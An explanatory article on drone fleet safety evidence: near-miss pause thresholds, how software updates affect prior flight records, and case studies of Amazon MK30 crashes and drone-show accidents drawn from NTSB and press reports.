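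The British accident investigator, AAIB, reported that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, corrupted one drone's height estimate during a 540-drone show. The drone's software calculated that it was descending and added thrust, so it climbed to 196 metres and left its permitted area. The motors then cut out automatically, and the drone landed 50 metres beyond the zone that the operator had kept clear. Vibration records from earlier shows might have revealed the motor's condition.

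Recorded separations are only as accurate as the drones' own position estimates, so the operator should check a sample of flights with ground radar or another independent tracker.

Operators need to total the hours flown outside the tested conditions separately. Suppose a fleet has flown 100,000 hours without a collision, 6,000 of them in stronger wind than any test covered. By the rule of three, the collision rate in such wind could plausibly be as high as one per 2,000 hours.

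Someone also has to review the records and act on them. After a helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, US investigators listed the FAA's failure to regularly review "available data" as part of the probable cause, KEYT reported.

### When to pause the fleet

A near-miss threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose the safety argument predicts two near misses a week. If they occur independently, the number in any week follows a Poisson distribution, which gives these probabilities of reaching a threshold:

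| Near misses in one week | Rate as predicted (2 a week) | Rate doubled | Rate four times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 37% | 90% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 11% | 69% |

The operator could investigate at five and pause the fleet at seven. A fleet that performs as predicted would then pause needlessly about once every four years. But if the near-miss rate doubled, the pause would come after about nine weeks on average.

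Counting near misses over a longer period as well helps the operator detect gradual changes. A threshold of 16 in four weeks has a 53 percent chance of detecting a doubled rate within that period, compared with 37 percent for four weekly checks with a threshold of seven, and it causes fewer false alarms. The operator should set all these thresholds before service begins, when there is no commercial pressure to explain away a bad week.

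Some events should stop flights the first time they happen, including a collision, an unexplained loss of height, a motor shutdown in the air and a sudden loss of contact. How many drones to stop depends on what they share with the one that failed. A new obstacle affects every drone on that route, and a software fault can affect every drone running the same version. Flights should resume when the operator has found and removed the cause, or has shown that the remaining drones don't share it.

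### Tolleson: two drones and one crane

Public accident records are a limited test of these ideas, because there is no public evidence that the aircraft in the following accidents fly policies trained with collision penalties. The accidents are informative about gaps in testing and causes shared across a fleet, but they are not evidence for or against learned navigation.

On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports, an independent site that republishes records from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, has a factual report on each drone. Together they give this sequence:

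| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The mobile crane arrives at the site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area's rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data stop, about 46 metres west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58:08 | The second drone loses contact, about 49 metres east of the crane |

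The planned route was about 200 feet (61 metres) above the ground, and the crane operator estimated the crane's height at 197 feet. The next rooftop scan was due around midday, so a crane raised just after the morning scan could stand on the route unnoticed for about five hours.

The factual reports don't give a probable cause, but the sequence of events shows that both drones flew towards a crane that was missing from the morning's scan. Because the crane was still there after the first impact, a second impact was far more likely than any average collision rate would suggest.

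The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. If Amazon's system lost contact with the first drone at that moment, an automatic hold on departures would have kept the second on the ground. The expected number of further losses is roughly

$$L = r\,\tau$$

where $r$ is the number of drones reaching the hazard per minute and $\tau$ is the number of minutes before the operator stops or reroutes them. With one drone every nine minutes, a half-hour delay would put about three more drones at risk. A one-minute delay would put 0.1 at risk. Drones already in the air need a new route as well, since a hold on departures doesn't help them.

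Amazon suspended its Arizona deliveries and planned to resume them two days after the crash. According to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*, the company said an internal review had found no problem with the drones or their supporting technology. Amazon also introduced visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes.

FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the aircraft owners' association AOPA saw evidence of a "systemic problem". AOPA has the better case. The article also reports that Amazon designed the MK30 to make an emergency landing when it encounters unexpected obstacles. Either this function doesn't cover crane booms encountered during cruising flight, or it failed twice. More frequent inspections shorten how long a new crane goes unnoticed, but workers raised this one in only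 half an hour.

A simulated count of collisions between drones would not have revealed the hazard, because the two drones never came near each other. A count that included obstacles would have revealed it only if the simulator contained a crane that was missing from the drones' route data and that their sensors could fail to detect. In Huang and colleagues' simulated rooms, by contrast, the drones receive distance readings for every nearby column.

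### Waco and Huntington Woods: overhead cables

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an overhead internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery. The impact damaged its propellers, but the drone made a controlled emergency landing. Amazon reported the incident itself, paid for the repair and apologised to the customer. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB considered the incident too minor to investigate.

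A year later, on 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a cable after making a delivery in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. The fullest account is The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*, an entry in a register of robot incidents that draws on press reports. The drone hit the cable while climbing, lost a propeller, came down on a neighbour's garage or shed and got tangled in power lines. The electricity company briefly cut power to a nearby home to remove it. Amazon said no one was injured.

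Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that the FAA and the NTSB are investigating the crash. They have not yet established why the drone failed to avoid the cable. It is also unclear whether Amazon changed its cable detection or delivery procedures after Waco.

The two accidents began similarly, but one drone landed under control and the other fell onto a building. An MK30 can weigh up to 82 pounds (37 kilograms), so a fall endangers anyone underneath. For an operator, the Waco strike was a warning about this hazard, even though it did not meet the NTSB's threshold for an investigation.

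Ordinary testing would probably produce few such warnings. Amazon told Fortune that it had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by drone in 2026. If there were 300,000 deliveries and the cable strike in Huntington Woods was the only one, the 95 percent interval for the strike rate would run from one in 12 million deliveries to one in 54,000. A test programme of 5,000 deliveries would most likely have no cable strikes.

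Near-miss records would help only if the drone could detect the cable. A drone whose sensors miss a thin wire can pass 30 centimetres from it and record a normal flight. Amazon would need to check some delivery sites independently, for example by having people mark cables on the recorded video and comparing those marks with the drone's detections. The same data could make a simulator more realistic. Its collision count would reflect this hazard only if the simulator contained thin cables and its simulated sensors missed them about as often as the real ones do.

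### Oregon: a wrong height reading

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 at Amazon's test site in Pendleton, Oregon, dropped a package at a mock house and returned to land. It cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) above the ground and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres).

Press accounts and the investigators' findings differ on rain's role in the crashes. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's report, says the drones were flying in light rain. Citing NTSB documents, it says a software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, so the software wrongly registered a landing and stopped the propellers. However, FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

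The probable cause, as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power. The statement doesn't mention rain, so the established cause is the update and the wrong altitude reading, with rain at most a disputed trigger. This distinction is easy to lose in incident databases. For example, OECD's AI-generated entry *Amazon Drone Incident* presents rain as the cause.

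Bloomberg also reported that the MK30 lacked the previous model's backup sensors, two metal switches underneath the drone that the ground pushed in on landing. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, the older drone registered a landing only when at least two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) detected one. Under that rule, a false lidar reading alone would not have stopped the propellers.

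Amazon called the report misleading and objected to the assumption that the old sensors would have prevented the crashes. It said it had found other ways to do what those sensors did and now used several sensor inputs to prevent a false lidar reading from causing an accident. The voting rule makes the sources' claim plausible, but confirming it would require testing the old switches with the new software.

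Amazon kept delivering to customers for a month after the crashes, then paused the service on 17 January 2025 to change the software. It told GeekWire that the Oregon crashes were not the main reason for the pause. The company had found that dust at its Arizona site could also disturb the height readings. The FAA approved the changes in March, and deliveries resumed in April.

To reveal this failure, a simulator test needs to include both a height reading that is wrong by 60 metres and the landing software that acts on it. A simulator that gives the policy the drone's true height plus a little random noise would have missed it.

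Another test at Pendleton, in February 2025, shows how avoiding one collision can cause another. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), Amazon staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew a small drone above a hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. After coming to rest on the ground, it took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB attributed the loss of control to the MK30's failure to keep clear of an obstacle.

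A count of collisions between drones would record that encounter as a success. The staged test exposed the problem because it combined a threat from above with an obstacle below.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

The Oregon crashes followed a software change, so the aircraft's earlier landings were little evidence that later ones would be safe. After any update, the operator needs to decide which evidence still applies. Records of motor failures remain useful if only the route software has changed. Retraining a policy is a larger change because it can alter the policy's response to any situation, even where the developers intended no change.

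Frequent updates can prevent a fleet from ever demonstrating a low collision rate directly. At 1,000 flight hours a week and one update every four weeks, each version flies for only 4,000 hours. If a version has no collisions in that time, its record supports a rate below about one collision per 1,300 hours. Combining 75 versions gives 300,000 hours, but that total applies to the current version only if the updates didn't affect collision risk.

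The operator can recover some of this evidence by replaying recorded encounters through both versions. Where the commands differ, engineers can simulate what happens next and check whether the new version leaves less room. The replay should include ordinary flights as well as near misses, because an update may cause failures in situations that the old version handled safely.

Installing the update on a few drones first is also sensible. If 5 percent of the fleet carries it, those drones fly 50 hours in the first week. A fault that occurs on average once every 20 hours then has a 92 percent chance of appearing. But at the predicted rate of two near misses per 1,000 hours, the drones would average only 0.1 near misses that week, too few to show whether the rate had doubled. The first drones should also fly in different places, since a week of flights in Oregon provides little evidence of how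 the update handles dust in Arizona.

### Orlando: a missing file above a crowd

On 21 December 2024, drones collided during a 500-drone holiday show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one hit a child in the face and chest, seriously injuring the child. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a series of preparation errors but doesn't yet name a probable cause.

About five drones initially failed to accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi connection, restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still showed a fault. The other drones showed green, but nobody had sent them the file with their final flight paths. At takeoff, the layers of drones rose unevenly. The drones then collided as they moved into the first picture, and many fell. The operator and police recovered about 43 of the affected drones, and another five probably fell into the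 lake.

Two other errors reduced the distance between the show and the audience. The crew had rotated the show's position by 7 degrees, which shifts a drone by about 6 metres if it is 50 metres from the centre of rotation. The boundary that limits the drones' flight was also set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

The operator, Sky Elements, proposed allowing more preparation time, giving its pilots more training and having the chief pilot or a deputy verify every step before a show. An automatic check would also be useful if it compared the file on each drone with the approved show and blocked takeoff when they differed. The green status evidently did not involve such a check.

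A simulation of the planned show could have run thousands of times without a collision, because the simulated drones would have had the correct flight paths. The test would find this hazard only if it omitted the file or gave some drones an old one. It should also include an attempt to stop the show. In Orlando, the pilot let the remaining drones finish the show above the lake, judging that pausing and recovering them would be more dangerous.
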